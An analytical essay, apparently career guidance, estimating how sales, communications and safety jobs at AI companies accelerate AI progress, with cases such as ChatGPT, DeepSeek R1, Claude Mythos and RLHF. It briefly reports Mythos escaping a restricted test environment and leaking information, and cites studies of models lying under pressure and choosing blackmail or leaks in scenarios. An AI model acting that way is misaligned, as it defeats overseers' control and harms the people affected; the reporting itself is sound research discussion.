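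Anthropic says short-term compute costs "significantly more" than the same compute under a long contract, but doesn't give a figure. Suppose it costs 50% more. If someone at Anthropic had foreseen the demand and signed long contracts in time, the compute that cost $5 billion would have cost about $3.3 billion. The company could have spent the remaining $1.7 billion on more compute. If 60% of that had gone to research, research compute for the year would have been about 4% higher, which would have sped up development by eight days.

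Getting compute sooner also speeds up development. Suppose a new data centre provides 10% of a company's research compute, and a better contract gets it running a month sooner at the same price. The company would gain about a day and a half of AI development.

| Contribution | Increase in a year's research compute | Days gained, before dividing credit |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million in sales | 0.015% | 0.03 (40 minutes) |
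| $1 billion sales partnership | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| $10 billion funding round in 2026, if chips are available | 17.5% | 31 |
| $5 billion of short-term compute, ordered early instead | 4% | 8 |
| Data centre with 10% of research compute, a month early | 0.8% | 1.6 |

These deals need engineers, lawyers, executives and a willing supplier, so one person may contribute only a small fraction of the total. But someone responsible for a tenth of the eight days would still account for 19 hours, about six times what an average additional technical employee adds in a year. People applying for jobs in finance or procurement may not realize that, at a company short of chips, they could be closer to the bottleneck than many researchers.

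### Taking money and chips from rivals

These figures describe progress at one company. If an investor puts $10 billion into Anthropic instead of OpenAI, Anthropic moves ahead but OpenAI has less to spend, and the frontier may hardly move. The estimate for a whole job accounts for this with s, the number of days the frontier moves for each day the company gains.

The amount investors will put into AI companies doesn't seem to be fixed. CBS News reports that SpaceX, which has its own AI business, raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026. That was a record until Anthropic broke it five months later. If frontier companies had been competing for a fixed amount of money, Anthropic's sale should have been difficult. Some buyers probably sold shares in other AI companies to take part, but the money could also have come from cash, bonds or shares in companies unrelated to AI. A fundraiser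 who brings in first-time AI investors adds more to the field's total funding than one who wins over a rival's usual backers.

A similar argument applies to chips. If the world's supply is fixed for a year, a frontier company can get more only by outbidding another buyer, but that buyer needn't be a frontier company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Most AI compute was outside the frontier companies. When a frontier company outbids a bank that wants chips for fraud detection, more of the world's chips are used to develop the next frontier model. This can't continue indefinitely, because the frontier companies will eventually have to bid mainly against each other.

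A company can also take sales from its rivals. When a customer moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, Anthropic gains the revenue that OpenAI loses. The two companies' combined revenue has grown quickly, but that is weak evidence that any particular contract added to the total. A salesperson whose customers all had similar contracts with a competitor may add almost nothing to the field's total income.

### When customers slow research down

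Customers and researchers use the same chips, so a sale can slow research before it helps. OpenAI shows both effects. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from the equivalent of 386,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2024 to 1.7 million in 2025. Customers took about half in 2025, so research got a smaller share than the year before. OpenAI's research spending still nearly doubled, according to a projection that Epoch AI cites.

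The timing can change the result for a single sale. Suppose Anthropic sells to the $10 million customer but can't get any additional chips for a year. Serving the customer takes at most $1.8 million worth of compute. If all of that would otherwise have gone to research, the sale sets the company back by about 20 minutes. A year later, the company spends $3.5 million of the revenue on research compute. Its budget is four times as large by then, so it gains only ten minutes, and the sale slows it down slightly overall. If the company instead puts all $8.2 million left after serving the customer into research compute, it gains about 23 minutes, which roughly offsets the delay.

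Anthropic's rush to rent extra compute suggests that the truth is usually between this and the original 40 minutes. Companies can get some chips quickly if they pay enough, so a new customer doesn't take all of its compute from researchers. Customers didn't simply crowd out research in the third quarter. Even after paying the high prices for compute, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion that quarter without a $2 billion non-cash charge for its donation-matching programme.

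Commercial work could also slow research by taking up researchers' time. A team with a launch in six weeks will fix the next model's coding errors before it tries an idea that might take two years. The clearest recent evidence is Epoch AI's explanation of why OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Scaling up post-training further would have taken more time, and Epoch AI, judging from outside the company, thinks strong market pressure probably led OpenAI to choose an earlier release over a larger training run. Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI probably used more total compute to develop GPT-5, including experiments, than it used for GPT-4.5, so the pressure doesn't seem to have stopped research.

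Safety staff have resigned from OpenAI over a lack of support, which suggests that products may slow safety work more than capabilities work if they displace the research that is hardest to sell. Someone who takes a sales job hoping to slow capabilities work could then slow safety work more.

Competition for customers also gives companies a reason to do more capabilities research. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI do more of the work of improving AI, and says the company expects to lose to rivals if it doesn't succeed. Anthropic's slower growth after a few unpopular models is consistent with that expectation. A salesperson can take up an engineer's week with a customer's requests, but losing customers to a better model may persuade the whole company to spend more on its next one.

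The argument that commercial work slows AI development is fairly weak. Serving customers can slow research for months when chips are short, and deadlines can favour small improvements over long projects. But research spending at both companies has grown quickly alongside their sales. A job that mostly adds customers probably speeds up development over several years, though only slightly for most employees.

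### Selling narrow tools and selling the best model

Some commercial jobs have much less to do with frontier research. A small company might sell software that sorts insurance claims, using a cheap model that anyone can download. None of its revenue goes to a frontier company, and its customers don't need a more capable model every few months. Expert 6 in the 80,000 Hours survey was relaxed about applied projects like this.

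If the software uses Claude or GPT, part of its revenue goes to a frontier AI company. Suppose the small company earns $10 million and pays Anthropic $2 million for access. Under the same assumptions as before, that speeds Anthropic up by about eight minutes instead of 40. A job at the small company is like a sales job at Anthropic but with a smaller effect, and the share of revenue spent on the model is a reasonable measure of how much smaller.

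Selling direct access to the most capable model is more closely tied to developing the next one. Many of these customers want AI to do harder work with less supervision and can switch when a rival releases something better, so their contracts encourage a company to spend on general improvements that help every customer. A contract for a fixed, simple task gives the company more reason to make an existing model cheaper, although the revenue can still fund research.

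Customers can also provide data, which can speed up development more than their payments do. A programmer who uses a coding assistant shows which suggestions work, which ones need correcting, and what a finished program should do. If the company is allowed to train on those sessions, it can use them to build better reinforcement learning tasks. If one large customer's data made the company's training 0.1% more efficient, that would speed up development by about two hours, three times as much as the $10 million in revenue would. The company could also get the money from an investor, but not exactly the same data.

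Customers don't always let AI companies train on their data. Mowshowitz lists the data-retention terms of Anthropic's Fable model among the company's commercial problems in the third quarter, which suggests that businesses care about how their data is handled. Even without training on that data, a company can learn from its customers. The engineers who fit models into a client's business see where the models fail and can ask the post-training team to fix the problems. How much such a job speeds up AI development depends less on what the client pays than on whether the lessons are used only for that client or to improve the next general model.

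## Do marketing and public demonstrations make others move faster?

Engineers and salespeople mostly speed up their own employer. Publicity can also speed up other companies, because anyone who sees a demonstration can decide to build something similar. Communications jobs can therefore have an unusually high s, the number of days the world's frontier advances for each day the employer gains.

Hype based on true claims shows rivals that something is possible and that people will pay for it. Exaggerated claims can attract as much money, but some of it goes into ideas that don't work. Warnings can also be advertisements, since a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is announcing that the model is very powerful.

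### Who reacts

Very large deals make up about 73% of the value of AI investment worldwide, according to *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026), so a few investors decide where most of the money goes. What a company tells them in private probably matters more than advertisements that millions of people see, although large investors are also the best at checking what they hear.

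Share prices respond to new AI models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers 29 releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and finds that the shares most sensitive to AI outperformed the least sensitive in the days around the releases. Investors seem to respond less when companies only talk about AI. *A Scoping Review of ChatGPT Research in Accounting and Finance* (2024) describes one study in which companies that mentioned ChatGPT in official filings saw little change in their share price, and another in which only companies with substantial AI investments earned significant returns. These findings don't separate the effect of a model from the effect of its publicity, and a higher share price doesn't necessarily lead anyone to buy more chips.

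Publicity can also attract founders and recruits, but perhaps slowly. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* reports that the median of an AI hiring index for 27 countries was still negative in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, and turned positive in 2024. Rival executives can react within weeks. Governments may respond with money, restrictions or both.

### ChatGPT and Google's "code red"

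OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022 as a free research preview. Within three weeks, Google declared a "code red", according to The Mainstream's *Sundar Pichai recalls Google's 'code red' moment as ChatGPT shook the company*. Chief executive Sundar Pichai moved teams from other work to develop and release AI products, as 9to5Google's *Google at 'code red' over ChatGPT as teams reassigned* reported at the time. Co-founder Sergey Brin, who had stepped back from daily operations, became active at the company again. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in early February 2023.

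Google would almost certainly have released a chatbot eventually. Its researchers had invented the transformer, and Fortune (2023) attributes the delay in releasing a chatbot to caution about letting the public use the company's AI. Microsoft was also putting billions of dollars into OpenAI, which would have worried Google even without ChatGPT. ChatGPT probably brought Google's public release forward by months, and perhaps by more than a year. Its effect on Google's research is harder to judge, because a company can release a chatbot sooner without speeding up its research.

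In December 2025, three years after Google did the same, OpenAI's chief executive declared a "code red" because Google's Gemini models were doing so well (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*). If the 2022 alarm helped Google improve Gemini, then OpenAI's launch strengthened one of its most dangerous competitors, but nobody knows how good Gemini would have been without that alarm.

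OpenAI did all this without a large advertising campaign. It had been selling developers access to similar models for months, but few people outside the industry noticed until it launched a free web page where anyone could type a question. So the people who decide what to release, to whom and at what price can affect rivals far more than the people who write the advertisements.

### DeepSeek's R1 and a misleading number

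The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025 and let anyone download its weights. Taboga (2026) finds in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science tests. DeepSeek charged $0.55 to process a million tokens (pieces of words) of input, while OpenAI charged $15 for an early version of o1.

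DeepSeek had also reported spending only about $5.6 million on computing power to train the base model. That figure left out earlier research and test experiments, which can cost far more than the final training run, as they did at OpenAI. Anyone who took it as the cost of catching up with OpenAI was misled. Analysts also later doubted DeepSeek's cost claims, most of which nobody outside the company had confirmed. R1 may still have been cheap to train by the standards of the time, because estimates for other models, such as $79 million for GPT-4, also leave out most research.

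Public attention peaked on 27 January, a week after the release, when DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's US store and Nvidia had lost about $590 billion in market value, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026). Share prices moved mainly after outside analyses and the app's popularity figures had begun to circulate, so users and analysts seem to have done more to spread the news than DeepSeek's own announcement did.

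Taboga compares the market's reaction with what happened in July 2026, when another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3. That model was also close to the frontier, but Moonshot charged typical frontier prices and did not claim that training had been unusually cheap.

| Change in share price or index | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
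| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI company) | not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI company) | not listed | −17.1% |

Investors apparently took R1 as a sign that AI would need fewer chips, and Kimi K3 as a sign that Zhipu and MiniMax had a strong new competitor. The releases may not have caused all of these changes, because both came during earnings season, and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran also affected markets in July 2026.

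Investors soon stopped believing that AI needed far fewer chips. If they had kept believing it, the exaggerated claim might have slowed development by reducing the money for data centres. Instead, cheaper AI led people to use much more of it, and Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew from $44 billion to $82 billion over the year to April 2026.

R1 may also have encouraged other companies to release models that anyone can download. OpenAI did so in August 2025, and Taboga reads this partly as a response to Chinese competition. But Meta and Google had been releasing such models since before R1, and several Chinese companies were already working on theirs. R1 gave them a published method and a popular success to point to. Some governments restricted the product, including Australia, which banned it from federal government systems within weeks, but these restrictions didn't stop anyone from copying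 the research.

### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public, because it was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers. The company gave access to large firms such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to over 40 other organisations that maintain important software, with up to $100 million in usage credits. The launch included briefings for the American and British governments and a 244-page technical report, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*.

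Many people read the warning as an advertisement. A Chinese commentator translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* accepts that the safety concerns were partly genuine, but sees the restricted release as a way to justify high prices. The commentator says Anthropic was "telling you exactly how strong that model is" while refusing to let people use it. In On my Om's *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (2026), the technology writer Om Malik objects to the model's name because a mythos is a story that people accept without checking.

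In this case, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model and found it was a step up from earlier ones. So the warning was largely true, and it was also excellent publicity.

OpenAI announced its own security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, a week later. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, called it OpenAI's answer to Mythos. But OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) dates the model's access programme to February and describes preparations for more capable models over the following months. Anthropic's publicity may have changed the date or wording of the announcement, but it can't have caused work that had already begun.

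The stronger evidence is GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released around two weeks after Mythos. The institute found that its attack skills were similar to those of Mythos, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute thinks such skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. OpenAI must have done nearly all the training before Anthropic's announcement, so the publicity seems to have had almost no effect on OpenAI's short-term response.

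Companies that were further behind had more to learn from the announcement. A co-founder of Zhipu (also called Z.ai) said in June that China would have a model comparable to Mythos by the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Analysts in China at the consulting firm IDC complained that Chinese companies had no access to Mythos and were short of security talent and research funding. Such complaints can help persuade a government or investor to fund a rival model, but they aren't evidence that any funding resulted.

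### Publicity and regulation

One defence of publicity is that it frightens governments into acting, and Mythos is the best example so far. The US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve warned the heads of large banks about it on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). ChinaTalk reports that the American government has since set up what the policy analyst Dean Ball calls a "de facto involuntary licensing regime" for frontier models.

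Anthropic itself had to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after releasing them, to comply with export controls. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July, according to Willison. During the suspension, OpenAI updated its security model. On a test of reproducing known software flaws, OpenAI's model scored 85.6% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, but Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) found that OpenAI's model met with much less fanfare and political resistance.

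Axios says it is unclear why Anthropic was treated differently, and mentions reports of personality clashes between the company and the administration. Anthropic also announced its model first. The case therefore doesn't establish that loud publicity brings regulation and quiet releases escape it. If publicity was part of the reason, though, the controls penalized the company that had given the loudest warning and left a similar capability on sale elsewhere.

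The warning did some good whatever its effect on the law. Companies could look for flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable tool, and Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security groups. In an estimate for a communications job, such benefits belong in b, the other good the job does. A new law that delays the next model belongs in s, and can make s negative if it slows the whole industry by more than the publicity speeds it up. A suspension of less than three weeks at one company is far from enough to show a slowdown that large.

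### What a launch might be worth

The rule that converts money into days can also roughly estimate the effect of publicity. If a launch led the company's strongest rivals to use 10% more research compute over the next year, their next models would arrive about 18 days sooner. If the rivals would have added that compute three months later anyway, the launch would account for only three months of extra compute, and the gain would fall to about five days.

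Most of that reaction would be to the product, since a strong product gets noticed without much help. ChatGPT and R1 both support this. But presentation can affect how much attention a model gets, as the quieter reception of OpenAI's security model suggests. If presentation accounts for a tenth of the rivals' reaction, the people responsible for it have brought the rivals' models forward by about 11 hours.

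Suppose the presentation also brings the company $100 million in extra sales, which speeds up its own progress by roughly seven hours. If one of the rivals is in the lead when the next models appear, the frontier moves forward 11 hours compared with the company's seven, and s is about 1.6. If the company stays in the lead, the frontier moves forward by the same seven hours as the company, and s is 1. If the $100 million comes entirely from customers who leave a rival, that rival slows down and s may be close to zero.

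All the amounts in this example are invented, and the 10% matters most. That figure is plausible when a launch reveals a market that rivals have neglected, as ChatGPT's did. For a routine update that every rival expected, even 0.1% may be too high, and the whole effect would then be less than ten minutes. Publicity therefore probably has a low s in most weeks and a very high one on a few occasions. An additional technical employee gains a company about three hours a year. The person who decides how to present one important launch could easily exceed that, while a colleague who writes posts about minor features might never come close.

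### Hype as a distraction

Some of the best-known critics of AI hype don't worry about superhuman AI. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, argue in their 2025 book *The AI Con* that "AI" is mainly a marketing term for a collection of different technologies. In their view, hype helps companies sell systems that do a worse job than the people they replace. It also helps companies use writers' and artists' work without permission and build data centres that burden people nearby. They see talk of human extinction as part of the same sales pitch, because it makes the products seem powerful and draws lawmakers' attention away from people AI is already hurting.

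The claim that companies greatly exaggerate what their models can do has become harder to defend as the models have improved. The British government's tests found that Mythos and GPT-5.5 do have dangerous skills. But the claim about distraction can hold even if companies don't exaggerate. A company's model can be very good at breaking into networks while the same company sells a hospital a poor chatbot, and officials who spend a week on the first problem have less time for the second.

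People who fear that hype shortens the time to dangerous systems disagree with Bender and Hanna about what those systems will become, but they would give similar advice about many marketing jobs. Both would tell a candidate not to exaggerate a product's abilities, make a chatbot seem like a person, or persuade investors that every industry must buy AI immediately. Both think, for different reasons, that the money this attracts makes things worse.

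Bender and Hanna would presumably prefer an accurate demonstration to an inflated one, because it lets buyers see what the product does badly. For someone worried about acceleration, though, an accurate and impressive demonstration can be more harmful than an inflated one, because it gives rivals reliable information about what to build. The two sides also disagree about warnings. Bender and Hanna see a company's warnings of catastrophe as advertising, while people who believe the warnings may accept some advertising if it gets governments to prepare.

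### Could hype slow AI down by causing a crash?

A marketer might also reason that inflated promises will eventually disappoint investors and cause a crash that slows AI down. R1 is only a mild test of this, because the fall in share prices lasted days and demand for chips kept rising. A real crash could have a much larger effect, because frontier companies need new money to pay for the computers they have ordered.

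Even so, the plan is a poor one. The hype speeds up development now, but the crash may never come. If it does, the chips will still exist, and surviving companies can rent them cheaply. Safety teams may also be among the first to lose staff. People who want less money to go into AI can decline to help companies raise it.

### What secrecy prevents

A company can publicise what its model does without publishing how it works. Anthropic did this with Mythos, whereas DeepSeek published its method as well, which spared rivals many failed experiments.

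Expert 5 in the 80,000 Hours survey makes the strongest case for secrecy: "Closed is cooperating. Open is defecting." Expert 6 thinks publishing bottleneck work is probably harmful on balance, but not obviously so. Companies have a reason to publish, because many good researchers want credit for their discoveries. Expert 5 therefore advises candidates to get a clear statement that the company's research will always stay closed, and to avoid teams whose members would be unhappy about that.

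Secrecy about methods doesn't prevent distillation, because rivals need only the model's answers. Taboga reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. Nobody has settled whether the accusations are true, and Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that it used such data to train Kimi K3.

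Copying of this kind has limits. Suppose the copy has a small chance, ε, of departing from the original's behaviour at each step. The chance that it does so at least once in a task of T steps is

1 − (1 − ε)^T

If ε is 1%, this comes to about 10% for a task of ten steps and 63% for a task of a hundred. The copy has seen only the situations the original got into, so it may not be able to recover from its own mistakes. A model trained with reinforcement learning has practised recovering from its own mistakes. Companies can make copying even harder by showing only the model's answer and hiding its reasoning, which would be the most useful part to train on. R1 showed its reasoning, which was unusual at the time.

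Taboga doesn't think these limits are decisive, because a copy can still score well on popular tests. Withholding the whole model is more effective. A Chinese article quoted by ChinaTalk predicts that if companies stop selling their best models, lagging competitors will struggle even to find out how those models solve problems.

Keeping methods secret doesn't hide a result that a company has announced, and the result alone can help rivals decide what to use their compute on. Secrecy also can't stop rivals from making the same discovery independently, as GPT-5.5 shows. And it harms safety, because outside researchers can't test a model they can't access.

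### Which communications jobs matter most

Launch strategy probably has the largest effect. The people in charge of it decide whether to release the model to the public, whether to make it free, what to reveal about it and how long rivals wait for details. Those who design capability demonstrations have nearly as much effect, especially if they find a striking use that competitors haven't thought of. A video that repeats what everyone has already seen has little effect, even if many people watch it.

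Investor messaging reaches the few people who decide on the largest deals. As with fundraising, it matters most when it brings new money into the field. Telling investors that the technology will replace most office work within three years can do that, and some of the money will go to competitors. A claim to be better than a rival probably won't bring in new money.

Documentation and customer support affect rivals much less. A clear guide to an existing product helps customers use it, which brings in a little revenue, but it rarely gives a competitor a reason to change its plans. Technical writers should still check what they are asked to explain, since a detailed account of a new training method can save a competitor months of work.

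Incident reports usually have little effect on the pace of AI, and they can do a lot of good by helping other companies and regulators learn what went wrong. They can also serve as advertising. During testing, the AI model Mythos escaped from a restricted environment and leaked information to the internet, and news coverage of its launch presented this alongside the model's other feats. Writers can reduce the advertising effect by describing the failure, its consequences and the fix in plain terms, without making the model sound brilliant.

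## Do safety jobs speed up capabilities too?

Safety researchers usually want other companies to copy their methods. If a method also makes models more useful, its inventors may speed up AI more than most engineers do. The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which safety researchers developed and almost all chatbot makers then adopted.

### How a safety technique became a product

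It is hard to write a rule that defines a good answer, but people can often recognise one. RLHF turns their judgement into training in three steps:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the company trains a model to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each new request, and people say which they prefer. The company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices.
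3. The first model practises on more requests. The reward model scores its answers, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. A penalty stops the model from drifting too far from where it started, because it might otherwise find odd answers that the reward model overrates.

In the second step, the reward model gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores to fit people's choices:

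chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If A scores one point higher than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people judge its actions and train it to act in ways they rated highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble once AI did things that people couldn't easily judge. But he wanted a working basic version first, so that researchers could study its failures and build better methods on it, such as having AI systems help the human judges.

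OpenAI trained ChatGPT with RLHF, using almost the same methods as for its earlier model InstructGPT. The training made the model answer questions, follow instructions and usually refuse to write abuse. Both safety researchers and customers wanted a model that did what people intended.

### How much did RLHF speed AI up?

In early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, Christiano made a "wild guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent during the years he did it, and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. He thought this put him among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most, but not in the top ten.

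He gave such a low estimate mainly because he thought companies could get nearly as good a product by training models to imitate good answers, which is only the first step of RLHF. He also thought they would have developed the rest themselves once it became commercially important. He attributed ChatGPT's success mostly to its free, convenient chat page and to the public not having noticed how good language models already were.

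Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed. He compared ChatGPT's effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI and attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. Christiano estimated that AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT; Habryka estimated eight to sixteen. On Habryka's figures, RLHF brought AI forward by at least four to eight weeks.

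Habryka soon pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious in February 2023 for its hostile replies. An outside commentator had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took its behaviour as evidence that companies needed RLHF to make a chatbot they could sell. But poor training data may have caused the hostile replies instead, so the example doesn't settle the question.

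Christiano conceded that starting early on RLHF brought less benefit than he had planned, because the more ambitious methods he had hoped to build on it turned out to need models roughly 100 times larger than he expected. Safety researchers could have worked on something else while they waited for those models.

Since then, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all used RLHF in their chat models. Companies have also replaced many of the human judgements with AI judgements, and some train directly on people's choices without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning behind reasoning models keeps the third step of RLHF but needs much less human feedback, because a computer can check many of the answers. Experience with RLHF probably helped companies get this newer training working, an effect that neither Christiano nor Habryka could have counted in early 2023. However, how quickly rivals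 adopted RLHF supports Christiano's claim that companies would have developed it without him.

### Do safety tests measure safety?

RLHF makes models better at giving answers people like, and people like answers from capable models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked how many safety tests also reward general capability. The title refers to presenting general progress in capabilities as progress in safety.

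They first took the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests and put them on the same scale. They then used a standard statistical method to find the weighted combination of tests that best separated the models. This combination captured about 71% of the variation between the models and gave each one a capability score. Finally, they compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means they are reversed, with the most capable model ranked least safe.

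| What the test measures (higher scores are safer) | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (two tests) | 62% and 79% |
| Answering hard science questions, for research on supervising AI | 78% |
| Matching confidence to accuracy | 20% |
| Avoiding bias (three tests) | −37% to 33% |
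| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules | −43% to −28% |
| Not just agreeing with the user | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge that helps build weapons or attack computers | −88% to −81% |

Capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so the tests in the first four rows are hard to tell apart from capability tests. Overall, about half of the safety tests tracked capability closely. How closely a test tracks capability can depend as much on its formula as on its topic. For example, researchers often use the Brier score to measure whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, but the score also rewards the model for being right. Its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, compared with 20% for a formula without this reward.

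These correlations show that more capable models do better on some safety tests, not that safety researchers make models more capable. That matters more for b, the good a job does. If the next model will avoid common misconceptions better simply because it is larger, a researcher who spends a year on the problem adds little lasting safety.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 tests and partly replicated this result. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to each other, although more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. In one popular bias test, models are told only that a man and a woman both go to the gym, then asked which of them is strong. A model may pick the man because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Tests of whether models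 refuse harmful requests were an exception, and mainly reflected a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

Capability is a poor guide to how models behave under pressure or when they act on their own. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a correlation of 87%), but honesty under pressure to lie fell (a correlation of −60%). *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that models with more knowledge completed more customer-service tasks but were more likely to choose blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios. The link between knowledge and choosing blackmail or leaks almost disappeared when the study added newer models, so it may not hold generally.

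New models don't reliably behave better than the ones they replace. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared nine models with their predecessors and found that misbehaviour fell in five and rose in four. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 was much more capable than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but slightly worse at avoiding harm. *LPS-Bench* (2026), by contrast, found that models that followed instructions better were usually safer when operating computers as agents, but it left out runs in which the agent failed to complete the task.

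Safety researchers therefore have the most to add on problems like honesty under pressure, which larger models don't seem to solve by themselves.

### The case against safety research at AI companies

Remmelt Ellen thinks technical safety researchers do net harm by working at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, for four reasons given in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024). Safety researchers can't invent general ways to contain models as fast as other engineers make the models more complex and connect them to more systems. Their work also helps capabilities, because companies can use alignment and inspection techniques to build better products, and research on dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas. Under competitive pressure, managers may tell safety staff to work on products instead. And a company that looks serious about safety finds it easier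 to recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and win customers.

Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours replied in the comments that safety research at these companies isn't net harmful, and that even some non-safety jobs there can be the best next step for some readers. In its guide, 80,000 Hours accepts that RLHF, for example, arguably sped up the whole field, but guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk overall. It also says people disagree strongly about which research does. However, Ellen's complaints led 80,000 Hours to remove two jobs from its board. One was an engineering post on a team that handles human data, which RLHF needs, and the other was for a prompt engineer, who works out how best to word requests to a model.

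The reply doesn't answer Ellen's first and most important reason, that safety research can never catch up. If that is true, the research has almost no benefit, and even a few hours of acceleration makes it harmful. But Ellen's post asserts this without showing it. The evidence that managers move safety staff is also weak, because it is a second-hand report about Google that Ellen couldn't confirm. The argument about products is stronger because RLHF is a real example, but it doesn't apply equally to every safety job.

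### Evaluation, interpretability and security

Evaluation staff can speed up AI by giving other researchers a target. Ren and colleagues point out that a published test works as a competition. For example, the science questions in their table were written for research on supervising AI that knows more than its supervisors, but Wang and colleagues use them to measure general knowledge. Evaluators who work out how to get the best performance from a model can also pass those techniques on to product teams. A private test for one dangerous skill helps colleagues improve models much less, and it can delay a release.

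The benefit depends on the quality of the test. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 safety tests and found that 79% reduce safety to a pass or a fail, ignoring how severe a failure would be. Wang and colleagues found that on one test of recognising unsafe behaviour, a model that always answers "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 real models. An evaluator who produces misleading scores like these could help a company release a model it should have held back.

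Interpretability research could speed up AI by showing engineers why a model fails or which parts of it are useful. Outsiders can't easily tell how often this happens, because a company that found a better training method this way would have reason to keep it secret. A tool that only detects deception is less likely to speed up AI than a general account of how models learn, although that account may also do more for safety in the long run.

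Security staff add very little to capabilities. They can even reduce spillover by stopping rivals from stealing a model or its training methods. They do have some effect on speed through sales, because their work can help a company win cautious customers.

Safety teams also use chips. If a team of 20 takes 1% of a company's research compute from capabilities researchers, the rule from the sales estimates implies that the company loses about 1.9 days of progress a year. That is a little over two hours per safety team member, nearly as much as an additional technical employee adds. There is no slowdown if the company buys extra chips for the safety team instead.

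### Two questions to ask about a safety job

The first question is whether anyone would still want the work if it brought no commercial gain. A method for catching models that hide their intentions passes this test easily. Making a chatbot misread fewer requests mostly fails it, because a product team would want that for commercial reasons. Commercial value makes it more likely that the company would have done the work anyway, though it doesn't make the work harmful. The answer can change over time. Few companies had a commercial use for RLHF in 2017, but by 2023 they all did.

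*When is AI safety research harmful* explains why the commercial value of safety research can be a warning sign. Nobody could profitably sell a cleaning robot that occasionally killed babies, so obvious failures keep some AI systems off the market. A researcher who fixes only the failures customers notice removes that obstacle and may leave less visible dangers in place.

The second question is whether the work reduces risk by more than its speedup adds. Suppose again that a year's delay would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. A safety researcher who brings the frontier forward by three hours then needs to lower that chance by about three in a million to break even. Christiano's work needed to lower it by about one in 10,000, given his estimate that it sped things up by a few days. RLHF as a whole needed to lower it by roughly one in 1,000, given Habryka's estimate.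 Nobody can measure such small changes, but an applicant should at least be able to name the danger that the team's work reduces and explain why a larger model wouldn't reduce it anyway.

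## If someone else would take the job, does it matter who does?

Most of the estimates for engineers and safety researchers compare a company with the employee to the same company with one fewer. But if a candidate turns down an offer, the company will usually hire someone else. The replaceability factor, k, is the share of a worker's contribution that would not have happened anyway. If an engineer adds three hours of progress a year and k is 0.1, taking the job adds only 18 minutes a year. Some people doubt that k is ever that low, and others doubt that a low k excuses taking a harmful job.

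### The argument

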